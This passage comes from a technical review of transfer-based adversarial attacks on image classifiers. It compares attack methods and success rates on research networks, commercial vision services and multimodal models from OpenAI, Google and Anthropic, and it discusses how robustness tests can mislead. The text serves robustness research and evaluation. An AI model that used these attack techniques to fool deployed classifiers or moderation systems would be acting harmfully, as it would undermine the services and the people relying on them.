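2. Add each pattern to the current image, and pass every noisy copy through five random chains of one to four transformations.
3. Compute the gradients for these 25 copies and for the image itself, and average them.
4. Update the image with momentum, as in MI-FGSM.

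Ten steps take 10 × (5 × 5 + 1) = 260 gradients, compared with ten for I-FGSM. More copies give better results, up to a point. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT as the victim, Guo, Liu and colleagues measured these rates:

| Copies per step | Gradients in total | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 260 | 58.7% |
| 100 | 1,010 | 71.2% |
| 900 | 9,010 | 76.3% |

The improvement levelled off at around 20 noise patterns and 20 chains, or 400 copies per step. Even the smallest of these settings beat all eight competing attacks in the same test, the best of which reached 56.1%.

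Guo, Liu and colleagues justify OPS by arguing that the victim lies close to the surrogate in the space of all possible classifiers. They measure distance as the difference between two classifiers' average losses on ordinary images. By this measure, any two accurate classifiers are close, even if they rely on completely different signals. The argument does not explain why the transformed surrogates resemble real victims, so the case for OPS rests on the experiments.

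Those results held up reasonably well when Liang and colleagues reran OPS with a ResNet-50 surrogate, the same budget and 299-pixel images. OPS fooled ViT on 79.5% of the images, about 11 points below the benchmark's 90.6%, though the number of copies, the image size or the version of ViT may explain the difference. PIA reached 60.0% on its own and 64.5% when half of its copies came from SID, an attack that resizes the image to several scales. Adding PIA's transformation to OPS raised the OPS rate to 82.3%.

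Low untargeted transfer is therefore no longer typical in this setting. With a budget of 16 steps and enough computation, an attacker who has one ordinary ResNet-50 can fool most undefended ImageNet classifiers, including transformers, on most images. However, a budget this large can leave visible noise, and the surrogate and victim models learned the same 1,000 classes.

OPS also does well against several defences. Against DiffPure, it succeeds on 88.9% of images, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM. Its 60.9% success rate on the adversarially trained network is less impressive. If that network mislabels about 40% of images without an attack, OPS changed the label on only about a third of the images the network would have labelled correctly.

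### Attacking features instead of labels

The layers in the middle of a network respond to parts and textures of objects, and different networks may share more of these features than they share exact scores. Feature-level attacks therefore replace the usual loss with one that depends on a middle layer. FIA minimises a weighted sum of the layer's outputs:

minimise the sum over k of wₖ × Fₖ(x′)

Here Fₖ(x′) is the strength of feature k. The weight wₖ is the gradient with respect to that feature, averaged over copies of the image with random parts masked out. If a feature supports the correct class in most masked copies, it probably belongs to the object, and FIA suppresses it. If it supports the class in some copies and opposes it in others, its weight is close to zero.

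In the benchmark, FIA had a higher success rate than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (71.2% versus 57.9%) but a slightly lower one on ViT. Targeting the features that matter to one convolutional network seems to help more against another convolutional network than against a transformer. BFA tries to separate features that only the surrogate uses from features that other networks probably share, and it reaches 52.7% on ViT, so how an attack chooses features evidently matters more than whether it uses them.

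### Changing the surrogate

SGM leaves the surrogate's weights alone and changes only how the attack computes the gradient. A ResNet consists of blocks that add a correction r(z) to their input z, so that each block produces z + r(z). In simplified form, the slope of a block is 1 + r′(z), where the 1 comes from the direct path, called the skip connection. SGM uses

1 + γ · r′(z), with γ between 0 and 1

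and so gives the direct path more influence. With a slope of r′ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the direct path's share of the gradient rises from a third to a half. On ViT this lifts the success rate only from 14.5% to 18.9%.

Further training of the surrogate achieves much more. DRA trains it to minimise

classification loss + λ × distance between ∇ log p(y | x) and ∇ log q(x | y)

The first gradient gives the pixel changes that make the surrogate more confident in class y, and the second gives those that make the image more typical of real images in that class. The constant λ sets the balance between the two goals. Once the gradients point in the same direction, an attack that lowers the surrogate's confidence in "dog" also makes the image less typical of real photographs of dogs, which should lower other networks' scores for "dog" too.

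DRA reaches 75.3% on ViT. It reaches 70.8% on the adversarially trained network, well above OPS, and 85.7% on randomised smoothing, where OPS reaches 69.4%. The best attack on ordinary networks is therefore not the best against every defence.

A transformer can also serve as the surrogate. LL2S, an attack that exploits redundancy inside a vision transformer, crafts images on ViT that fool Swin in 92.7% of cases and ResNet-50 in 76.8%.

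### Using several surrogates

An ensemble attack looks for a perturbation that works on several networks at once. The simplest version averages their losses:

maximise (1/K) × [L₁(x′, y) + L₂(x′, y) + … + L_K(x′, y)]

Other versions average the networks' scores or probabilities before computing one loss. Averaging reduces a pattern's effect to about 1/K of its former size if the pattern works on only one of K networks, but not if it works on all of them.

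The benchmark's plain ensemble combines ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. Attacks made with it fool ViT on 32.2% of images. That is about twice the rate for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, but below the 54.3% for BSR on ResNet-50 alone. All four networks in the ensemble are convolutional, so a perturbation that fools all four may not fool a transformer such as ViT.

Wang and colleagues' scores hardly support their conclusion that adjusting the weight of each surrogate works better than equal averaging. Across all 13 classifiers, three of the four methods they cite for it do worse than equal averaging, and the fourth, AdaEA, does better by 0.3 points. The clearest gain comes from MBA, which trains the surrogates further to produce many slightly different versions of them. MBA reaches 53.7% on ViT.

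Ensembles and transformations work well together. Liang and colleagues combined PIA and SID with four convolutional surrogates and raised the transfer rate to ViT from 64.5% to 80.1%.

The benchmark also covers attacks that train a separate network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. Training takes time, but afterwards each new image needs only one pass through the generator. The best of these attacks, LTP, trains its generator to change a classifier's internal features as much as possible. It fools Swin on 94.1% of images and ViT on 53.5%.

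### Transfer to a chosen label

Targeted transfer remains much harder, even with 300 steps. The table shows the share of images that each classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
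| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.0% | 21.6% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 100% | 80.5% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 0.2% |

SU optimises the perturbation on the whole image and a random crop together, so that any part of the image should push the classifier toward the target class. The attack always succeeds on the surrogate but almost never on ViT, so a perfect white-box score is very weak evidence that a targeted attack will transfer.

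Logit directly raises the target's score. The usual loss is close to zero once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 99%, so raising the probability further barely reduces it. The raw score has no upper limit, so the attack can keep increasing the target's lead, which may partly survive on another network. CFM mixes the image's internal features with those of unaltered images, which forces the attack to make the target's features stronger than competing ones. Everywhere splits the image into small regions so that the perturbation covers all the parts a victim might rely on.

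L2T does best, although it was not designed specifically for targeted attacks. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) describes the attack, which gives each transformation a probability. At every step, L2T draws several sequences of transformations, uses them to update the image, and then adjusts the probabilities, so the mixture of transformations can change as the perturbation develops.

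Even L2T almost never succeeds against the adversarially trained network, and it succeeds less than 3% of the time against randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. HGD is the exception, with a success rate of 86.8%. Adding surrogates is not enough on its own, since the plain ensemble of four convolutional networks did not make ViT give the chosen label for any of the images.

The benchmark's targeted scores for OPS are too doubtful to show that targeted attacks can overcome defences such as adversarial training. The benchmark reports that OPS produced the chosen label on 45.2% of images against the adversarially trained network, but on only 13.0% against the undefended ViT. No other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeds 0.3% on the adversarially trained network. Wang and colleagues themselves write that all the targeted attacks do poorly against defences, and Guo, Liu and colleagues report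 only untargeted results for images. A rate of 45.2% would be unremarkable for an untargeted attack, so the OPS scores may count any wrong label as a success.

### Slightly robust surrogates

The near-zero rates on adversarially trained networks may partly reflect using an ordinary surrogate. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) kept the attack the same and varied the surrogate's training, using versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with different ℓ2 budgets. The attack was run on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label. It combined momentum, random transformations and smoothed gradients over 300 steps, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the results for the version of the attack that maximises the target label's raw score.

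| Surrogate's training budget (ℓ2) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel image, changes each pixel value by only about a fifteenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. Yet this training raised the success rate of targeted attacks on ViT from 3.9% to 33.4%.

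The best amount of robustness in the surrogate depends on the victim. Convolutional networks were most vulnerable to attacks made on the surrogate trained with a budget of 0.1, while ViT and CLIP were more vulnerable to attacks made on the one trained with a budget of 1. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would have to compromise between these budgets.

Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the features each network uses. A slightly robust network does not use the most fragile features, many of which are peculiar to one network, but it still uses many that ordinary networks rely on. A very robust network does not use those shared features either, so an attack designed against it leaves them unchanged.

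To test this, they made adversarial examples that imitate a chosen pattern of activity in the surrogate's last layer before the scores. Examples made with slightly robust surrogates had a similar effect inside other networks, but the effect carried over much less with ordinary or highly robust surrogates. This supports their explanation, but all their surrogates were versions of ResNet-50, because training other robust ImageNet networks would have taken too much computation.

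The pattern changes when the victim is also robust. Targeted examples from an ordinary surrogate did not transfer to networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, but the success rate rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa tested this on a wider range of networks in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025). They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. For the main transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight mostly larger ones as victims, with both versions of each. They ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16 steps.

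The MIG attack combines momentum with integrated gradients. It averages gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, rather than using the gradient at the image alone. It then multiplies the average by the pixel values. The table gives the victim models' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
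|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained networks generally make more mistakes on unaltered images, but that can't explain the 13.16% accuracy, because the same victims were 48.09% accurate against attacks from ordinary surrogates. The effect appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers. When surrogate and victim were both adversarially trained, the victim's accuracy fell to 9.02% if both were convolutional networks and to 11.95% if both were transformers.

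Awad and colleagues call this a paradox and warn that widespread adversarial training could give attackers better surrogates. They propose that developers measure both how well a network withstands attack and how often attacks on it transfer to other networks. However, the adversarially trained surrogates had an advantage of 35 percentage points against other adversarially trained networks, compared with 6 against ordinary ones. Since they did more damage to both kinds of victim, they were the better choice in this test for an attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained. The test's budget of 16 steps is four times the 4/255 that the RobustBench leaderboard uses for ImageNet, so it allowed much larger changes than adversarially trained networks usually have to resist.

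## Do transfer attacks work on image-recognition services in use?

The attacks in the previous section targeted public networks, most of which had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as the surrogate. Companies that sell image recognition publish neither their networks nor their training data. In 2016, Liu and colleagues tested transfer attacks on Clarifai's service with only a few hundred images and judged the answers by eye. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, made 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks, sent them to services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, and set fixed rules for what counts as a wrong answer.

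### What changes outside the laboratory

An attacker does not know such a service's architecture, size or training images. The training data may also keep changing. Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that it has access to billions of images a day and continues to learn from new data. The service probably also preprocesses each upload, and a pure transfer attack sends no queries that could reveal how.

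A commercial service also returns several labels, each with its own confidence score, while an ImageNet classifier picks one label from a fixed and much shorter list. Amazon's AWS Rekognition labelled an unaltered photograph of a baseball "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). All three are right, but a test based only on the top label would count an error. For a handwritten zero, the service returned "text", "number" and "symbol", so an attacker can learn little about such a service from the small images of digits used in many laboratory studies.

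### How Mao and colleagues counted errors

Mao and colleagues tested two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and telling men from women in photographs of faces. Google's service did not offer the second task. For each task, they attacked 200 photographs under 180 settings, which combined nine attacks with different surrogates. In 162 of these settings the surrogate was a ResNet. They varied its depth, its training images and whether it was first trained on all of ImageNet. The budget was 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255. They noticed mild noise in some images at this strength and describe the experiment as a stress test.

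They scored the object-recognition answers as follows:

1. For each class and each service, they read every label that the service returned for the unaltered photographs and marked by hand the ones that fitted the class.
2. They ignored labels with a confidence below a threshold.
3. They counted an attacked photograph as misclassified if no fitting label remained.
4. They counted it as matched if a label remained that fitted the surrogate's wrong answer.

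Suppose an attack makes the surrogate label a photograph of a baseball "lemon", and the service returns "fruit" at 70% confidence and "sports" at 40%. With a threshold of 50%, only "fruit" remains, so the photograph is both matched and misclassified. With a threshold of 10%, "sports" also remains and fits a baseball, so the photograph is matched but not misclassified.

For each service, Mao and colleagues looked for a score threshold that removed as many doubtful labels as possible without much reducing accuracy on unaltered photographs. They chose 50% for Google and Amazon, which gave high scores to most of the labels they returned. They chose 10% for Baidu and Alibaba because those services gave low scores to many of their labels, and a 50% threshold would have removed too many correct ones.

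The hand-made lists can bias the results in either direction. A list that includes too many labels hides some misclassifications and produces false matches, while one that includes too few counts some correct labels as misclassifications and misses some real matches.

### Average rates on four services

These are the average rates for object recognition over the settings with ResNet surrogates:

| Service | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's wrong label |
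|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

In the other task, the three remaining services mistook 3–8% of the women for men and 4–12% of the men for women.

Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures because the tests covered only a few classes and used hand-made lists and different thresholds. The ranking also depends on the measure. Alibaba has the lowest misclassification rate but one of the two highest matching rates.

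The success rates include errors that the services also make on unaltered photographs, so Mao and colleagues go too far in claiming that even inexperienced attackers can succeed more than 20% of the time on some services. The benchmark in the previous section apparently also includes such errors.

Their regressions give some idea of how much this matters. They split the misclassification rate into contributions from the service, the attack and the surrogate. The first three columns of the next table are estimates calculated from these contributions, assuming that an attack adds or removes the same number of percentage points on every service. The last column gives measured rates for random noise.

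| Service | DeepFool on ResNets | FGSM on ResNets | FGSM on VGG-16 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 18% | 30% | 45% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 14% | 26% | 42% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 2% | 14% | 29% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 1% | 14% | 30% | 25.4% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, and such perturbations usually transfer badly. Its 18% rate on Google is therefore surprisingly high, and Google may have misclassified many of these photographs even without an attack. However, Mao and colleagues report that the four services were about equally accurate on unaltered photographs, which makes it hard to explain why Google's rate is so far above Amazon's.

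They made the random noise by moving each pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, repeating this up to 1,000 times per photograph until the surrogate gave a wrong label. This method used no gradients, yet it did more damage on every service than was estimated for FGSM on ResNets, which changes pixel values by the same amount. The comparison is loose because the surrogates may differ, but much of the damage from changes this large seems to come from their size, and only part from information the surrogate's gradient gives about the service.

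The choice of attack and surrogate still mattered. FGSM with a VGG-16 surrogate did better than random noise on all four services, and its estimated success rate on Amazon and Alibaba was about twice as high as with ResNet surrogates.

### Which laboratory findings held

One-step attacks transferred better than iterated ones, as they had in the laboratory. With ResNet surrogates, FGSM scored about 7 percentage points higher than PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack scored about 5 points lower than PGD.

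Mao and colleagues conclude that the gradient at the original photograph is probably the information that transfers best. The length of the perturbations offers another explanation, since an iterated attack may move a pixel value back and forth and end with a smaller change than FGSM makes. Across the attacks, misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with ℓ2 length. Its correlation with the largest change to any pixel value was at most 0.41, and practically vanished once they controlled for ℓ2 length. The result for random noise also suggests that length matters.

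Other laboratory findings did not hold:

- **Simpler surrogates.** ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects, though the 18-layer version did best on faces. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version scored about 8 points higher than those with 11, 13 or 19 layers.
- **A best architecture.** An earlier laboratory study had found that attacks on VGG networks transferred best. On the commercial services, no architecture was best throughout, despite the good result for FGSM on VGG-16.
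- **A larger lead in the raw scores.** Some attacks can keep going until the wrong class leads by a set amount. In one test on Amazon's service, raising this lead from 60 to 200 cost the attacker about a quarter of the images, which never reached it, and did not raise the success rate. A larger lead in the probabilities did go with better transfer.

Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were about 5% more accurate. On objects, they lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 percentage points but raised the matching rate by about the same amount, so an attacker can't just look for the surrogate "most similar" to the service. Pretraining and the choice of training images explained only about 1% of the variation in misclassification rates, while differences between services explained about 64% and the choice of attack about 24%.

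The matching rates are closer to Liu and colleagues' finding that two fooled networks often give the same wrong label. Mao and colleagues instead present them as evidence against another of Liu and colleagues' findings, that targeted attacks almost never transfer. But for most of the nine attacks, the "target" was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, out of only ten classes. The two attacks that aimed for a particular label matched it less often than most of the others.

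Photographs that the surrogate mislabelled before the attack also transferred better. Mao and colleagues advise developers to test with such photographs. Part of this advantage may again come from counting ordinary errors as successful attacks, since a network is more likely to mislabel a photograph that another network mislabels.

### Varying the mismatch one part at a time

When an attack on a commercial service fails, researchers can't tell whether the cause was the victim model's data, its architecture or something else. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tried to attack large companies' services and realised that they did not know what data to train a surrogate on. For *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they built their own victim models to separate the possible causes of failure.

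They trained networks on three tasks with two classes each: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. The networks differed in three respects:

- The training photographs came from either Bing or Google.
- The architecture was AlexNet, ResNet-18 or VGG-11.
- The smaller class made up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the training photographs.

This gave 24 networks per task. Alecci and colleagues ran seven standard attacks on each network and tried the resulting images on all 24. They counted only photographs that the target network had labelled correctly before the attack, so ordinary errors do not inflate the success rates. They allowed large changes to pixel values, up to 0.3, or 76 steps out of 255.

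A difference in architecture weakened the attacks most. When the surrogate and victim had different architectures, most attacks almost never worked, even if the training photographs came from the same source. The best attack was TI-FGSM, the only one of the seven designed for transfer. It produces perturbations meant to keep working when the image shifts slightly. On images of men and women, it succeeded almost every time in four of the eight combinations of matches and mismatches between surrogate and victim.

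Attacks also transferred better when the task was harder. They transferred poorly on telling bicycles from motorbikes, which the networks did almost perfectly, and best on telling men from women, where the networks made the most mistakes.

Alecci and colleagues also tried simple edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring the photograph, adding noise or covering part of it with a black square. The simple edit beat the gradient attack in 24–30% of the comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the surrogate and victim had different architectures. This agrees with the random-noise result on commercial services, where an attacker with an unsuitable surrogate might do just as well without one.

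Imbalance in the target network's training data made one class easier to attack and the other harder. A network trained on four times as many women as men tends to answer "woman". Attacks on photographs of men then succeeded whatever the balance of the surrogate's training set, while it was extremely hard to make the network label a woman "man". An average over both classes would hide this difference, which could matter in practice because forbidden images are often the smaller class in a moderation system's training data.

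The source of the photographs mattered less. For photographs of men and women, attacks from surrogates trained on Bing images worked better against victims trained on Google images than the reverse, probably because the Google-trained networks were less accurate to begin with. For cats and dogs, the direction made little difference.

### Mismatch and adversarial training

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, repeated the experiment with victims trained to resist attacks. They used nine kinds of training, some based on gradient attacks and some on simple noise, and ran about 130,000 tests. For each test, they computed a mitigation rate:

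mitigation rate = (success on the ordinary victim − success on the trained victim) ÷ success on the ordinary victim

If training cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 10%, the mitigation rate is 80%. If the success rate rises from 5% to 7%, the mitigation rate is −40%, although only two more images in a hundred fool the network.

The mitigation rate was negative in 20.53% of the tests, meaning that training had made the victim easier to fool. Nearly three quarters of these cases involved weak attacks, which had fooled the ordinary victim on less than 20% of images. Only about 3% involved attacks that had fooled it on more than 60%.

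Marchiori and colleagues report that failures were most common when the surrogate and victim differed in both architecture and class balance. These combinations produced 32% of all failures when the data source was the same and 29% when it differed. But each of these two groups contains a quarter of all the pairs of networks, so they would produce many failures in any case. After a correction for the number of pairs, there is still a real gap, but it is much smaller than the raw shares suggest. Training backfired in roughly 25% of tests with different architectures and 12% of tests with the same one.

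The training was also milder than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Only a fifth of the training images were altered, and most of the methods prepared them in advance instead of attacking the current network at each step. The method that adapted to the network during training was among the most effective, with mitigation rates of up to 96.69% on bicycles and motorbikes.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to systems that detect faked images. It varies the data and the architecture but keeps the class balance equal.

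### Commercial services in 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images, so readers can separate the effect of the attack from ordinary errors. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table shows how often four Chinese services were right before and after MI-FGSM, the basic momentum attack from the previous section.

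| Service | Correct on unaltered images | Correct after MI-FGSM | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 44.8% | 45% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 25.0% | 61% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 29.7% | 39% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 24.7% | 47% |

If Niu and colleagues had counted every wrong answer as a success, as the 2022 study did, the attack would have had a 75% success rate on Tencent's service. But the service gave wrong answers for 53% of the images even before they were altered.

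The drop is still large for such a simple attack. Alibaba's service lost 36.5 percentage points in this study, while its average misclassification rate in 2022 was 6.4%, even with a larger budget. The studies used different images and rules for matching labels, so the figures do not show that the service became easier to fool.

The matching rule can also matter within a single study. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tests transfer from Inception v3 to Baidu's service, which recognises more than 100,000 categories. It counts an attack as successful under a looser rule if the service's top label is wrong, and under a stricter rule if the correct label is missing from the top five. The paper's own attack beat its competitors by at least 5 percentage points under both rules, but the test used only 60 images, so a 5-point lead is three images.

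Researchers also still attack these services by querying them, as Ilyas and colleagues did with Google's in 2018. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests a label-only attack on services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga.

### Multimodal models as image classifiers

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text, so a user can ask it what a photograph shows. Niu and colleagues tested five such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They computed each perturbation on three surrogates together (ResNet-50, Inception v3 and ViT-B), again with a budget of 16/255.

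They compared existing attacks with their own, GGS, which averages 20 gradients at each step. GGS computes each gradient at a point near the current image, which it reaches by moving a random distance in the direction of the previous gradient. The table gives the share of images that each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Unaltered | MI-FGSM | GGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 77.0% | 43.1% |
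| GPT mini | 84.0% | 77.3% | 37.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 85.6% | 81.8% | 61.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 80.9% | 76.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.3% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
| Average | 79.2% | 74.7% | 47.5% |

MI-FGSM had almost no effect on GPT-4o, and the five models lost about 6% of their correct answers to it on average. They lost 40% to GGS. Testing only with MI-FGSM, the older attack, would have made these models look almost immune to transfer attacks.

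The gap between the two attacks was similarly wide in the laboratory. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled ViT-B on 11.8% of images, and GGS fooled it on 60.2%. GGS raised targeted success on ViT-B only from 0% to 3.4%. All the tests on multimodal models were untargeted, so they do not show whether an attacker could make such a model give a chosen label.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Attacks have improved as well. Liang and colleagues report that their 2026 attack, PIA, also outperforms earlier transfer attacks on multimodal models.

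## How should robustness be tested when attacks are this sensitive to conditions?

A classifier is robust on an image, for a given budget, if no perturbation within that budget produces a wrong label. No test can try every perturbation, so when one attack fails, another might still succeed. The five multimodal models in Niu and colleagues' study lost about 6% of their correct answers to one transfer attack and 40% to another with the same budget, and neither figure is the models' true robustness.

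The three-pixel classifier from the first section shows how easily a test can miss an adversarial example. With a budget of 8, an attacker can move each value up or down by 8, which gives eight combinations. Only one of them (down, up, down) flips the label. A tester who tries one combination at random has a seven-in-eight chance of wrongly concluding that the classifier is robust on this image.

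For a whole set of images, this means that

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack

A stronger attack can lower the figure on the right, but the true value may be lower still.

### How a weak test makes a fragile network look safe

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran transfer attacks between ten ordinary ImageNet networks, using a budget of 8/255 and 5,000 photographs that all the victims labelled correctly before the attack. The table gives the average accuracy of the nine networks other than the surrogate.

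| Attack | Surrogate | Victims' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | EfficientNetV2-M | 95.46% |
| I-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 87.79% |
| Combined attack | ResNet-50 | 35.70% |
| Combined attack, surrogate retrained with MBA | ResNet-50 | 27.09% |
| Combined attack with SE | DeiT-B (a transformer) | 18.61% |

The combined attack adds momentum and several random changes to I-FGSM: noise, gaps in the perturbation, resizing and shifts. It changes only one copy of the image per step, so it takes little more computation than I-FGSM. SE treats one transformer as an ensemble of several networks.

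A tester who ran only I-FGSM would report that these networks keep about 90% of their accuracy under attack. But none of them has any defence, and a white-box attack would probably bring their accuracy close to zero, since PGD fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every image at half this budget.

Resizing can mislead a tester in the same way. Xie and colleagues found that enlarging the attacked images by one pixel undid almost every success of a white-box attack. But an attacker could have computed the perturbation at the new size, so the network was no more robust than before.

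### When an attacker with less access does better

An attacker with the classifier's weights can also use any attack that works without them, so the best possible white-box attack causes at least as many errors as any other attack with the same budget. If a transfer or query attack causes more errors in a test, the white-box attack used in that test missed some adversarial examples. The usual cause is gradient masking, but too few steps or a badly chosen step size can have the same effect.

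A 2021 defence listed on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of defended networks, added a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The original network had 66.56% accuracy under attack. The new one appeared more robust, with 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks. Adding a transfer attack computed on the original network reduced the new network's accuracy to 64.20%, lower than the original's.

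A query attack exposed a similar problem in k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 18.50%, but one run of a gradient attack and 30 runs of Square Attack, a query attack that uses no gradients, reduced it to 7.40%.

The testing tool *Auto-ART* (2026) includes this kind of check, screening each model for a discrepancy between white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15.

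Passing the check doesn't prove that a test is sound, since all the attacks may be weak. Combining the attacks image by image also helps. Suppose a white-box attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images, a transfer attack fools it on 35, and 20 images are in both groups. Together the attacks fool it on 45 images, so its accuracy under attack is at most 55%. Reporting only the better attack would give 65%.

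### What counts as a successful transfer

The same attack can have very different success rates depending on which images the tester counts. In an invented test with 1,000 photographs, the victim mislabels 200 before the attack and 350 afterwards, including the original 200. The attack fools the surrogate on 500 photographs, and the victim mislabels 300 of those.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
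|---|---|---|
| All wrong labels | 350 ÷ 1,000 | 35% |
| Correct answers lost | 150 ÷ 800 | 19% |
| Wrong labels among images that fooled the surrogate | 300 ÷ 500 | 60% |

Wang and colleagues use the first score in their 2026 benchmark, which probably explains why even weak attacks appear to succeed on about 40% of images against the benchmark's adversarially trained network. The lowest apparent success rate against randomised smoothing is similarly high, at about 26%.

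The benchmark's tables don't give accuracy on unaltered images, but there are two rough checks. First, the adversarially trained network comes from a 2020 paper, and Bunzel reports that robust ImageNet models from that year label 60.25% of unaltered images correctly on average, so an error rate of about 40% would be normal. Second, targeted attacks almost never succeed against this network, apart from the doubtful OPS score discussed earlier. Ordinary errors rarely match a label the attacker chose at random, so they add almost nothing to targeted scores.

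The next table assumes that the network mislabelled 39% of the images before the attack and that no attack corrected any of those errors.

| Attack | Reported success | Estimated share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 1% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 3% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 14% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 52% |

The reported scores make DRA look less than twice as effective as MI-FGSM, but by this estimate it does about 20 times as much damage. Counting all wrong labels therefore overstates the strength of weak attacks and hides most of the difference between weak and strong ones.

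The benchmark's averages have a separate flaw, because they include the networks on which the attacker computed the perturbation. The last column below excludes those networks, using the benchmark's individual scores.

| Attack | Reported average | Average without surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| Plain ensemble, any wrong label | 66.8% | 52.2% |
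| Plain ensemble, chosen label | 26.2% | 0.3% |

The correction makes little difference for OPS, which transfers almost as well as it works on the surrogate. It matters most for the ensemble, because four of the 13 classifiers in its average are surrogates. The targeted version appears to succeed a quarter of the time but almost never transfers.

### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

A recent attack isn't necessarily a strong test. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods did worse than older ones, and attributed this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. In their table, ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM have a lower average score than it does. Of the 15 image-transforming attacks listed after DEM, which extends DIM with several resizing factors, seven score lower than DEM.

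Part of the reason is that VMI-FGSM uses the gradients of many nearby images at each step, while some of its competitors compute only one gradient. Li and colleagues removed this advantage for three methods, including VT, the technique behind VMI-FGSM. VT adds noise to the image and computes 20 gradients per step, but a simple baseline that averaged 20 gradients from noisy copies did better. The baselines for the other two methods also did better, so most of the benefit probably came from averaging gradients over altered images.

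How much an improvement helps also depends on the attack it's added to. Li and colleagues tested several ways of preparing a ResNet-50 surrogate, first with I-FGSM and then with their combined attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | Victims' accuracy, I-FGSM | Victims' accuracy, combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| Adversarially trained | 47.49% | 43.00% |
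| Retrained with DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% |
| Retrained with MBA | 63.40% | 27.09% |

The adversarially trained surrogate and the DRA surrogate look best with I-FGSM, but under the combined attack both do worse than an ordinary ResNet-50, and MBA does best. A tester who chose the surrogate using I-FGSM would therefore pick the wrong one for the stronger attack.

Awad and colleagues found that attacks from adversarially trained surrogates do far more damage to adversarially trained victims than attacks from ordinary surrogates do. Testing a robust network only with transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates can therefore greatly overstate its robustness. It is better to use several surrogates, including robust networks and transformers, and report the lowest accuracy.

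### Budgets, images and files

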